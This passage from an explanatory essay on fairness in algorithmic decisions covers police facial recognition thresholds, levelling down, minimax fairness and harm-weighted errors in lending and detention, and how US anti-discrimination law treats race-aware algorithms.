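At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches about 100 times as often as searches for white women, whose rate was 0.1%. At 0.70, the ratio was about 5 to 1, but the gap between the two rates was 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80. The most quoted figure, 100 times, therefore comes from a threshold that is much safer for Black women than 0.70.

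Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its decision a month later.

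At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. This figure includes false matches as well as correct ones. With no threshold, the software would return a list of faces for practically every search, including searches for people who had never been arrested. To weigh the two errors, the council would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

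In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of correct matches. But its photos were mostly clear, and the police often have to use poor images from security cameras. A high threshold could reject many more correct matches in those conditions, so the forces' complaint may have been partly justified.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. The Home Office says the software, at its operational setting, finds the right person in more than 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower.

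A single threshold also gives each group a different balance of correct and false matches. Suppose the police make 1,000 searches for Black women who are in the database and 1,000 for Black women who are not. By the laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would produce 14 more correct matches and 87 more searches with a false match. For white women, it would produce 18 more correct matches and only one more false match.

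The police would therefore accept about six false matches to find one more Black woman, but almost none to find one more white woman. Long's objection to a badly calibrated risk score applies here, and it requires only that a false match hurt Black women as much as it hurts white women.

Who is falsely matched also depends on the mix of people the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.70, if the search photos reflected arrests in England and Wales. Black women made up 9% of these false matches but only about 1% of arrests among the groups in the test. White men made up 29% of the false matches and 69% of the arrests.

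The Home Office argues that people catch the software's mistakes, since a trained operator and an investigating officer must check each possible match and look for other evidence. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many innocent people police had questioned.

A police inspection a year later gave reasons to doubt this safeguard. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarizing Guardian coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead rather than evidence, and that some had acted without making enough further inquiries. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that police had kept custody photos they should have deleted. Some people therefore risk a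 false match only because police failed to remove them from the database.

Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. If that holds for real police photos, the police could reduce the unequal burden while losing fewer leads. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, also announced government plans for legislation and an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

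According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused its use of live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### Facebook's three steps

The dispute over the police threshold was hard to follow because nobody had stated how many false matches a correct lead was worth. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe how a team at Facebook tried to make such judgments explicit:

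1. List the costs and benefits that a system may produce for people in different groups.
2. Decide which of them matter most, and for whom.
3. Check that the system makes the chosen trade-off in practice.

The team gave the second step to the people responsible for products and policies, and treated the third as a technical question. It measured how many of the cases that only just reach the threshold really have the trait. Corbett-Davies was a co-author, and the method follows from his argument that fairness depends on what happens at the margin.

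Suppose a system removes posts that seem to break the rules. Among posts that barely reach the threshold for removal, 50% of one group's posts and 80% of another's actually break the rules. The threshold formula then implies that the system weights a wrongful removal the same as a missed violation for the first group, but four times as heavily for the second. If nobody chose that difference, the engineers should correct it.

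The team applied the same idea to human reviewers, whose decisions can also reveal different standards for different groups. The approach leaves room for harm weights, because the second step involves deciding whose harm matters most, but it does not supply them. A company that makes this choice in private may still favor its own interests.

### Weights by type and weights by group

None of these agencies gave an error more weight for a group that it harmed more. Philadelphia's officials weighted errors by type and used the same ratio for everyone. Amsterdam's officials compared groups but counted every needless investigation as equally harmful. Britain's police chiefs argued over a single threshold for all searches.

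Amsterdam chose its training weights, which depended on nationality, to close a statistical gap rather than to reflect the harm that errors do. Nakamoto and colleagues chose their penalties for kidney patients for much the same reason.

Weighting errors by harm would have given the city a different target. Suppose officials had evidence that a needless investigation did 1.5 times as much harm to a non-Dutch applicant as to a Dutch one, perhaps because a language barrier made it harder to answer questions. With the Dutch false positive share at 13.7%, they would have had to cut the non-Dutch share from 17.7% to about 9.1%, rather than to 13.7%.

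## Can weighting by harm hurt the people it is meant to protect?

Amsterdam could also have satisfied a harm-weighted rule without sparing any non-Dutch applicant a needless investigation. If a needless investigation again harms a non-Dutch applicant 1.5 times as much as a Dutch one, the city could have equalized the burdens by raising the Dutch false positive share from 13.7% to about 26.6%. Almost twice as many Dutch applicants would face a needless investigation, and nobody would be better off.

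### Levelling down

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that most methods for making classifiers fair level down by default. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses a larger share of future cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can help Black patients by moving borderline cases from "low risk" to "high risk", until the extra false alarms become too harmful. If a gap remains, they can close it only by telling some white patients who will develop cancer that their risk is low, which finds no more cancers in Black patients.

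Software takes the second step because an equality constraint sets the gap between two rates but not their level, and the software looks for the most accurate classifier that closes the gap. Reclassifying the people the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these people. The first few changes lose almost no accuracy and each further change loses more, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the change. On that scale, closing a 10-point gap by moving one group 10 points loses 100 units, while moving each group 5 points loses 25 + 25 = 50. Moving both groups therefore loses less accuracy, but it closes half of the gap by making the better-off group worse off.

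Mittelstadt and his co-authors ran tutorial examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. Each time, the gap between groups closed partly because the better-off group's rate got worse. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, so readers of their results would not notice this. In computer vision, Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group. That was probably a different failure, since the developers had measured errors on their training data and may have made their models worse.

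Harm-weighted parity does not always level down. In the two-group example, the court added 32 wrongful detentions in group B but removed 24 in group A, where each did more harm. A court could defend that transfer if the weights were right. But suppose the court cannot lower group A's false positive rate below 20% without releasing too many dangerous people. With weights of 3 and 2, it would have to raise group B's rate to 30% to reach parity, adding 80 wrongful detentions in B and removing none in A. The lower threshold in group B would also prevent some crimes, but if preventing them justified the extra detentions, the court should have chosen that threshold regardless of parity.

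Someone could defend levelling down as a way to build political pressure, because a powerful group that shares a burden has a reason to demand a better system. This might work in a city where the newly burdened group can see the harm and vote on the policy. But until the policy changes, this strategy harms the people who are wrongly investigated or jailed.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose "levelling up" as a remedy, which means setting a minimum standard for every group instead of a maximum gap between groups. For harm, the equivalent is a cap like the sufficientarian minimum, which would let the court cut group A's rate to 16% and leave group B's at 20%. Cutting group A's rate reduces accuracy, because once the court has released the borderline defendants in that group, it has to release people whom the classifier is more confident about.

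### Protecting the worst-off group

Another alternative is to make the highest group error rate as low as possible, which computer scientists call minimax fairness. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that no group can do worse under this rule than under equal error rates. If some classifier gives every group an error rate of 35%, the highest group error rate under minimax fairness can be at most 35%, so no group does worse.

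Their algorithm is a repeated game between a "learner" and a "regulator":

1. The regulator gives each group a weight.
2. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error.
3. The regulator raises the weights of groups in proportion to an exponential of their errors, so groups with high errors gain the most.
4. After many rounds, the final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

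With two groups, about 3,500 rounds guarantee a result within 1 percentage point of the best possible, provided the learner can solve step 2 exactly. The weights measure how hard a group is to predict, not how much an error hurts. To protect the group that suffers most, the regulator could multiply each group's error rate by its harm weight before comparing them, and the argument about the worst group would still hold.

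On the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and sex, the worst group under minimax fairness had an error rate of about 32.5% and the best about 29.5%. An algorithm that equalized the error rates put every group at 38% to 39%, which hurt even the group that had the most errors under minimax fairness. But the algorithm caused some of that harm. Diana and colleagues' reasoning elsewhere in the paper implies that a developer could equalize the rates at about 32.5% by adding errors only to the better-off groups. The researchers also measured these rates on the same data they used to build the models. In addition, there is no efficient way to solve step 2 exactly for yes-or-no predictions.

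They also measured how much total error increases when the group with the highest false positive rate is protected. The most accurate model had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Capping that rate at 5% produced a total error of 39%, and reducing it to zero produced 44%. A court can reach zero by releasing everyone, so a rule that only minimized the worst false positive rate would end pretrial detention.

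The last step, from 5% to zero, spares at most about three in every 100 defendants a wrongful label, but it misses about eight more who are arrested again. It reduces total harm only if a wrongful label is nearly three times as bad as a missed rearrest. The total error rate doesn't reflect any such difference in harm because it counts both mistakes equally.

Minimax fairness has its own weaknesses. When the only way to reduce one group's errors is to increase another's, the minimax solution usually gives the two worst-off groups equal errors. With only two groups, this equalizes errors overall. Minimax also gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. If group A bore 0.60 units of harm and group B bore 0.40, minimax would allow B's harm to rise to 0.58 to reduce A's to 0.59. Prioritarianism would allow a court to reject that change.

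### The error a constraint leaves out

A constraint can also hurt the group it favors if it counts only one of the two kinds of mistake. Ramnarayan's rule for loans equalizes the harm of wrongful refusals, so a bank may satisfy it by approving more applicants in the poorer group, some of whom will default. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, credit Liu and colleagues (2018) with discovering this problem in rules that require equal selection rates or equal opportunity. Those rules can push a bank to lend to people who are likely to default, and the defaults then lower the group's average credit score.

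The arithmetic depends on how much a default hurts compared with how much a repaid loan helps. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapt the model that Liu and colleagues used. In one version, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p)

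which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Someone with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while someone with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

Imagine a disadvantaged group of 1,000 applicants, of whom 400 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 70% chance and 300 have a 50% chance. If refusal leaves a score unchanged, the results are:

| Chance of repaying among those approved | Creditworthy applicants refused | Defaults | Average change in score, all 1,000 |
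|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40 | +21 |
| 90% or 70% | 21% | 130 | +23 |
| 90%, 70% or 50% | 0% | 280 | +12 |

The first expansion helps the group slightly on average, although 90 more people default. The second eliminates wrongful refusals but leaves the group with little more than half of its previous gain. The last row would be the best outcome under a constraint that counted only refusals. The bank could avoid this by also weighting defaults by harm, but it would need an estimate of how much harm a default does at each income, and Ramnarayan did not have one.

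### When the regulator misjudges who is worse off

Ben-Porat and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even if no loan hurts anyone. A regulator has to guess how much people benefit from loans, and a profit-maximizing bank will satisfy the regulator's rule as cheaply as it can.

In their example, scaled up here to 2,100 people per group, each group has three types of applicant, with 700 people of each type. The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

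| | Chance of repaying, by type | Loans without a rule | Creditworthy people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 75%, 75%, 25% | 1,400 | 86% |
| Disadvantaged group | 100%, 0%, 0% | 700 | 100% |

In this example, everyone benefits equally from a loan, so the second group is worse off because it gets half as many. The regulator wrongly assumes that only creditworthy people benefit and imposes equal opportunity. By that measure the first group is worse off, at 86% compared with 100%. Raising it to 100% would require the bank to approve the 700 people with a 25% chance of repaying, at a cost of 875. Refusing 100 reliable borrowers in the second group costs only 100, so the bank does that instead. The second group, which already had fewer loans, is left with 600.

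Ben-Porat and colleagues also proved that the rule cannot hurt the worse-off group if the regulator is right about which group that is, even if the regulator misjudges the size of the benefit. The bank's profit from each group is highest at the level of welfare the bank would choose for that group without a rule, and falls as welfare moves away from that level. The most profitable common level therefore lies between the two original ones, so the bank raises the worse-off group's welfare, and everyone in that group who already had a loan keeps it.

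The final step of the proof assumes that a loan does not make its recipients worse off on average. According to the paper, the assumption can be relaxed, but without it, extra loans to people likely to default could still do the damage Liu and colleagues described.

They also calculated how accurate the regulator's estimates have to be. If every assumed benefit is within a factor of α of the true one, the regulator will identify the right group whenever the measured welfare of the two groups differs by a factor of more than α². If the estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, one group's measured welfare would have to be more than 2.25 times the other's. The evidence on race and pretrial detention is uncertain enough that a court could fail this test.

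### Rules that become cheaper later

Decisions change people, so a rule that is costly today may be cheap later. Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a lender and its applicants would both do better under a fairer rule once the first round of loans has changed everyone's credit score. In their model:

1. The lender sets a score threshold for each group, choosing the pair that minimizes (1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness.
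2. Scores rise after repayment and fall after default. They stay the same or fall after a refusal.
3. The lender applies the same thresholds to the new scores.

The main tests measure unfairness either as the refusal rate of the group that the lender refuses more often (a maximin measure) or as the gap between the two groups' refusal rates (an egalitarian measure). A fairness weight is a poor choice if some higher weight would make either the lender or the applicants better off in step 3 without making the other worse off.

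With the maximin measure, very small weights are always poor choices if lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point leaves that person, on average, less costly to the lender than a refusal would. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs 5. The lender then breaks even on someone with a 5/6 chance of repaying. If that person repays and the chance of repaying the next loan rises to 90%, the next loan earns an expected 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the person defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing in that round. The first loan is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in the next round.

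The egalitarian measure needs two more conditions. It can level down by raising the threshold for the advantaged group, which loses the lender some good future customers, so the lender's gains from the disadvantaged group must outweigh those losses. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, since that would open a gap in the opposite direction.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the model on credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, using a simulated population of 500,000 that was 88% white and 12% Black. With no weight on fairness, the lender's threshold for Black applicants was about 655. A default always lowered a borrower's score by 150 points. The table shows the results for the maximin measure.

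| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that were poor choices | Threshold for Black applicants at the lowest remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | 550 |

The threshold for white applicants did not change. But with the egalitarian measure and a gain of 75 points, it rose from about 600 to 700 when λ was near 0.4. In that case, the lender's future loss was lowest with no weight on fairness, because white applicants were the large majority.

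The scores and repayment rates in this test are real, but the researchers chose how many points a loan adds or removes. The comparison also counts only losses after the scores have changed. This omits nothing for an applicant at the break-even point. But a lender that lowers its threshold by 75 points will lose money on the first round of loans, and the later gains may not cover that loss.

The more serious problem is that the damage a default does to the borrower is left out of both the lender's costs, since the lender can walk away, and the unfairness measure, which counts only refusals. The argument from the break-even point is the same whether a default lowers the borrower's score by 30 points or 300. Valdrighi and colleagues identify a safe range. When repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150, borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 67%, while the lender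 in the example breaks even at 83%. A fairness rule that extends loans to people between those two figures should raise their scores on average, but new loans to people below 67% lower theirs.

A lender's results can even improve because borrowers are doing worse. Valdrighi and colleagues showed this in an extreme case where scores could never rise and a default still lowered a score by 150 points. They compared a lender seeking profit with one seeking accuracy, which treated a wrongful refusal as being as bad as a default. As the weight on fairness rose, Black applicants became less likely to repay. Only the lender seeking accuracy gained from this.

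To see why, suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, so refusing them would be a mistake 40% of the time. If the lender approves them and they default, their chance of repaying drops to 10%, and the lender then refuses them and is wrong only 10% of the time. If they repay, the lender approves them again and is wrong 60% of the time. The average error rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%, which looks like an improvement on 40%.

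The same thing can happen to a measure of harm from wrongful refusals. If refusals damage people more than defaults do, a lender can reduce the measure by refusing more people, because applicants who are no longer creditworthy stop counting as wrongly refused. Similarly, if jail makes some people more likely to offend, as Heaton and colleagues found, wrongly detaining someone today makes detaining them next time look more accurate. A court that monitored only its harm-weighted false positive rate might see that rate fall while the people it detained became worse off.

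### What fairness costs the decision-maker

An agency considering harm weights will want to know how much performance it has to give up. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes the best available trade-offs, called the Pareto frontier. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves the decision-maker's results or fairness without worsening the other.

They used a table of benefits and harms like the one Baumann and colleagues proposed, and each group can have its own. They proved that every rule on the frontier uses a separate risk threshold for each group. The proof extends the swapping argument for equal false positive rates. If a rule does not use such thresholds, there are always two sets of people in the same group whose decisions can be changed to make the decision-maker better off without changing the group's average benefit.

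But the best threshold rule sometimes runs in the wrong direction, approving everyone below a certain probability and refusing everyone above it. This can happen when a positive decision helps some people and harms others. Their artificial example could describe a drug that cures sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. A sick patient gains 1 unit from the drug and a healthy one loses 1. The hospital gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one.

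If one group benefits more than the other, the hospital can close the gap by reducing that group's average benefit. The table compares three ways of doing so.

| Change in the better-off group | Patient's expected loss | Hospital's expected loss | Hospital's loss per unit of patient's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat someone with a 10% chance of being sick | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Stop treating someone with a 60% chance | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
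| Stop treating someone with a 90% chance | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.06 |

The hospital can narrow the gap with the smallest loss by giving the drug to people in the better-off group who are probably healthy. Once it has treated everyone in that group, the next smallest loss comes from refusing the drug to those most likely to be sick. The frontier in Wilms and Heitz's example follows this path, with one group's threshold falling to zero before the hospital starts refusing that group's most promising patients. This is a severe form of levelling down, because it harms both the healthy people who are treated and the sick people who are refused, and helps nobody in the other group. A hospital that followed the maximin rule would have no reason to do it, since reducing the better-off group's benefit does not raise the minimum.

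The usual fairness tests avoid this result because they treat a positive decision as equally good for everyone they count. Adding realistic harms to the table therefore makes the measure more accurate but also allows worse ways to satisfy it. An agency could prevent these by forbidding any rule that refuses people who are more likely to benefit than others it approves in the same group.

Finding the frontier requires only an estimate of how risk is distributed within each group, so an agency could calculate the trade-offs of several possible harm weights before building a classifier. The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, which excludes equalized odds. It also gives everyone in a group the same table, so it cannot represent a defendant who loses more because they have dependent children.

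Wilms and Heitz also compared their frontier with an existing algorithm, using American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The algorithm had no information about group membership, but when the target was a smaller gap in selection rates, it came close to using a different threshold for each group, apparently by inferring membership from other facts about each person.

### Making mistakes less harmful

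All of these methods change who suffers the errors, but a court can also meet a harm-weighted rule by changing how much harm an error does. Suppose it could reduce the harm of a wrongful detention in group A from 3 units to 2, for example by holding hearings sooner or helping detained parents with childcare. With false positive rates of 20% in both groups, the average burden would be 0.4 units in each. Total harm would fall from 680 units to 560, compared with 672 when the court adjusted the error rates instead, and nobody in group B would be worse off.

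Fines scaled to income show how this works when the harm is financial. If a city charged $250 to someone earning $25,000 and $1,200 to someone earning $120,000, a wrongful fine would harm both equally under the logarithmic model, so equal error rates would produce equal burdens.

Mayson's law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* presents the most ambitious version of this idea. She argues that prediction mirrors the past, so if police arrested Black people more often, an accurate forecast of arrests will flag them more often too. In her view, adjusting the algorithm only distorts the forecast, and a judge's intuition would reflect the same inequality less clearly. Mayson thinks a risk that nobody can measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion at all. When the data are sound, she would address inequality by changing the response to risk, with courts offering support instead of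 restraint wherever possible.

Her criticism applies more to Zhang's proposal, which changes the scores, than to Huq's, which changes only the threshold.

If the court responds with support instead of detention, a false positive may mean only that someone receives a service they did not need. If needless support did 0.1 units of harm, compared with 4 for a wrongful release, and support prevented crime as effectively as detention, the decision threshold would fall from 20% to 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4%. The lowest risk in groups C and D was 10%, so the court would offer support to all 2,000 defendants. Few people would object to the resulting false positive rate of 100% in both groups.

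Support probably would not prevent crime as well as jail does in the short term, which is the proposal's main weakness for the most dangerous defendants. Mayson's case also relies on the longer term, because support could improve the circumstances that make people risky. But support comes with conditions, as closer supervision did in Philadelphia. An agency that lowered its threshold because it considered its program harmless could bring many more people under that kind of control.

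### Different stakes for different groups

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, also change the consequences of a decision, but their aim is to avoid the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity that arises when base rates differ. They do this by changing people's incentives so that the base rates become equal.

In their model, each person decides whether to comply with a rule, such as paying taxes honestly. Compliance has a private cost, and a classifier later makes a favorable or unfavorable decision based on imperfect evidence. The stakes, r, are the difference in value between the two decisions. With a favorable decision as the positive one, someone complies if

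cost of complying ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the chances of a favorable decision for people who comply and people who do not. The agency first equalizes both rates across groups, adding some randomness if necessary. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each complies. The base rates are now equal, so predictive parity holds as well.

In one example, half of the first group would comply without any incentive, but only 16% of the second group would, because complying is a greater burden for its members. If the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 0.5, setting the stakes at 0 for the first group and 2 for the second makes 50% of each group comply. The statistics are then fair by both standards, but the same decision has no consequences for the first group and large ones for the second.

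Penn and Patty proved that when one group faces higher costs of compliance throughout, its stakes have to be higher. Higher stakes could mean a larger reward or a harsher penalty, and either way an honest person whom the classifier wrongly rejects loses more. Since the error rates are equal, the disadvantaged group bears the greater average harm from wrongful rejections. This conflicts with the logic of harm weights, because harm-weighted parity would require the agency to reduce that group's errors or its stakes.

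Equal stakes are sometimes possible, but they can lead to levelling down. In another example, 50% of one group and 84% of the other would comply without incentives. The only equal stakes that produce equal compliance are negative, so the agency punishes people for complying, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups. To rule this out, Penn and Patty also require that the classifier never discourage compliance. They show that some pairs of groups can meet every condition at once.

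The model applies only when people know the stakes and can respond before being classified. These conditions plausibly hold for taxes, safety regulations or welfare rules. The model does not fit a risk score based on a defendant's criminal record, because changing the stakes cannot change what the defendant has already done.

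## Does the law allow errors to be weighted differently by group?

A court or bank that wanted to weight errors by harm could do it in three ways:

- It could set a separate weight or threshold for each race.
- It could apply one rule to everyone, but use data on race to train the model or check its errors.
- It could base the weights on another trait, such as income, age or having children to support.

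Some methods combine these designs, which the law treats differently. Ramnarayan bases the weight of a wrongful refusal on income, but the step that adjusts the bank's decisions also uses the applicant's protected group. Two applicants with the same income and the same original decision can then have different chances of getting a loan because they belong to different groups.

A bank could avoid this by setting its refusal rates by income alone. Suppose a wrongful refusal does 4 units of harm to a poor applicant and 1 unit to a rich one. If the bank wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy poor applicants and 20% of creditworthy rich ones, the average harm is 0.2 units at both income levels. Two racial groups would then bear the same average harm, whatever their mix of incomes. This works only if the bank's error rate at each income level is the same for both races, and the bank needs data on race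 to check that.

### Strict scrutiny in the United States

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds public bodies, such as courts and police forces. When a public body classifies people by race, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the classification is necessary to serve a compelling interest. Hellman points out that this test applies even when officials want to help a disadvantaged group. She thinks different risk cutoffs for Black and white defendants would trigger strict scrutiny and probably fail it.

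Equal protection also gives little help to a defendant who complains that equal error rates hurt one group more. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Georgia's death penalty based on statistical evidence of racial disparities. As Huq explains, a challenger has to prove that officials acted because of race, not just that they knew what the effect would be. The Constitution therefore doesn't require a court to weight errors by harm, and it probably forbids weights based on race.

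### Huq's argument before and after 2023

In 2019, Huq argued that equal protection law could accommodate algorithms that take account of race. He gave several reasons:

- Lower courts let police look for suspects of a particular race when a witness has described one. A model trained on crime records is similar, because it also relies on facts about past crimes.
- Judges object to racial classifications partly because of the message they send, and the public cannot see inside a secret algorithm.
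- An official who supplies data that include race has not personally chosen race as the reason for a decision.
- Leaving race out can make predictions worse. In one study of probation and parole, it reduced accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

Huq also noted that courts do not always strike down policies under strict scrutiny. In 2016, the Supreme Court had upheld a University of Texas admissions policy that considered race.

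That precedent lost most of its value in 2023, when the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The Court held that the universities' goals were too vague for judges to measure, that race counted against some applicants, that the programs relied on stereotypes, and that they had no end point. The ruling also undercut proposals modeled on university admissions. *Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020), for example, had recommended affirmative action for sentencing algorithms.

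In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about voting districts, the Supreme Court repeated that it had previously accepted only two interests as compelling enough to justify government use of race: preventing imminent danger in prisons and remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law. The Court added compliance with the Voting Rights Act as a third, but only after reading that act narrowly.

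Reducing the harm of wrongful detention is not on this list. A court system could cite its own past discrimination, such as the evidence that bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia detained Black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants. But the natural remedy for unequal thresholds is to use the same threshold for both groups, not a higher one for Black defendants.

Harm weights would meet some of the Supreme Court's 2023 objections to race-conscious admissions better than the universities' goals did. Judges could check a weight because it is a number, and it could expire when the harms became equal. However, nobody has measured the weights well enough for this purpose. Race would also count against some people, such as the extra members of group B whom the court wrongly detained to reach harm-weighted parity.

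Huq's comparison with suspect descriptions still holds after the 2023 ruling, which addressed a different issue. But the comparison is a stronger argument for using race to predict crime than for weighting harms by race. Hellman explains why. Police who follow a witness's description are generalizing about how reliable witnesses are, not about Black people. The census can ask about race because collecting the information has no direct effect on anyone. She infers that a racial classification is suspect when it has a direct effect and relies on a generalization about a racial group.

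On this account, a model could use unstable housing to predict reoffending by white defendants and ignore it for Black defendants, if housing did not help predict reoffending among Black defendants. A harm weight that differs by race fails both parts of Hellman's test, because it directly changes who goes to jail and relies on the generalization that detention hurts Black defendants more. Even the part of her argument that permits some uses of race is uncertain, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on suspect descriptions or racial questions in the census, and she wrote before 2023.

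Whether an adjustment is legal can depend on how it is made. If biased arrest data inflate Black defendants' scores, a court could use a higher cutoff for them, or it could correct the scores inside the model and apply one cutoff to everyone. The court would detain the same people either way, but Hellman's argument covers only the correction inside the model. Zhang's proposal to lower Black defendants' scores would not count as a correction, because it would apply even to accurate scores.

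### Using race only to train or test the model

Hellman thinks developers may collect data on race and choose to equalize the ratio of errors between groups, because neither step treats any individual differently based on race. Kim (2022) similarly argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that using race to remove bias from a model is not racial classification.

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, are less confident. They imagine an employer who finds that a screening model favors white applicants and retrains it on reweighted data, or replaces it with a less accurate model that has a smaller racial gap. A judge could call either response racial discrimination under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled for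 the firefighters who sued. Amsterdam's reweighting of its training cases by nationality could face a similar objection in the United States.

The New Haven candidates had already spent months preparing for the exam, so judges may read the case narrowly. A developer who compares several models before scoring anyone is in a stronger legal position than one who withdraws a model after seeing who passed.

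The Court's direction makes this area of law hard to predict. Johnson (2025), in *Race, Affirmative Action, Antidiscrimination, and the Roberts Court*, observed that the justices had so far declined to adopt the most far-reaching arguments for colorblindness. But Banks and colleagues report that, five weeks after the *Callais* decision, a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

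### Sex-specific risk scores

Judges apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex, which must serve an important goal and be substantially related to it. The best-known case about sex and risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of the COMPAS risk score at his sentencing, partly because it took account of sex. The court rejected his challenge and accepted that including sex made the scores more accurate. As Humerick notes, it also required judges to explain the other factors behind a sentence and required COMPAS reports to carry warnings about their accuracy and proper use.

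*Loomis* gives only limited support to group weights. The claim concerned due process, so the court did not decide whether the scores satisfied equal protection. The court approved the use of sex to estimate risk, which is different from using it to measure harm. The gap between men and women with the same score in Broward County is a reason to consider sex when estimating risk. The court did not hold that judges may set a higher threshold for women because jail hurts them more.

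### Income, age and dependants

Under the Constitution, judges usually ask only whether a classification by income or age is rational. Statutes can be stricter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, limits how lenders use age and forbids them to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. It also forbids discrimination by race, and that ban is a serious problem for the adjustment step in Ramnarayan's method.

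Judges can apply strict scrutiny even when the trait is neutral if officials deliberately use it as a substitute for race. Hellman thinks they are unlikely to do so when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group, since the Supreme Court had encouraged universities to look for neutral ways to increase minority enrollment. But in a 2024 dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that even a neutral admissions policy can be intentional discrimination if officials adopt it to change a school's racial makeup. The Court has not adopted that view.

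A court that gives extra weight to defendants with children should therefore have evidence that losing a parent harms children of every race. A weight based on neighborhood is riskier if officials chose the neighborhoods for their racial makeup.

### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

American law has another way to deal with unequal outcomes. Under disparate-impact law, a neutral practice can be illegal if it puts a racial group at a disadvantage without enough justification. The Supreme Court applied this rule to employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. A case has three stages:

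1. The person suing shows that a practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The defendant shows a good enough reason for the practice.
3. The person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the defendant refuses to adopt.

Harm weights could help a judge compare the alternatives at the third stage. Banks and colleagues point out that a model can have several disparities at once and that reducing one often increases another. Existing doctrine gives judges little guidance on which matters most. A measure of harm would provide one answer, but employers could not respond by adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, because the 1991 law that put disparate impact into statute also forbids those practices.

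Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate-impact claims:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump's Executive Order 14281 tells agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department removes disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money |
| June 4, 2026 | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) replaces its enforcement plan to comply with the order |
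| June 9, 2026 | The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional |
| June 12, 2026 | The same office concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability |
| June 30, 2026 | The EEOC rescinds two documents that are nearly 40 years old |

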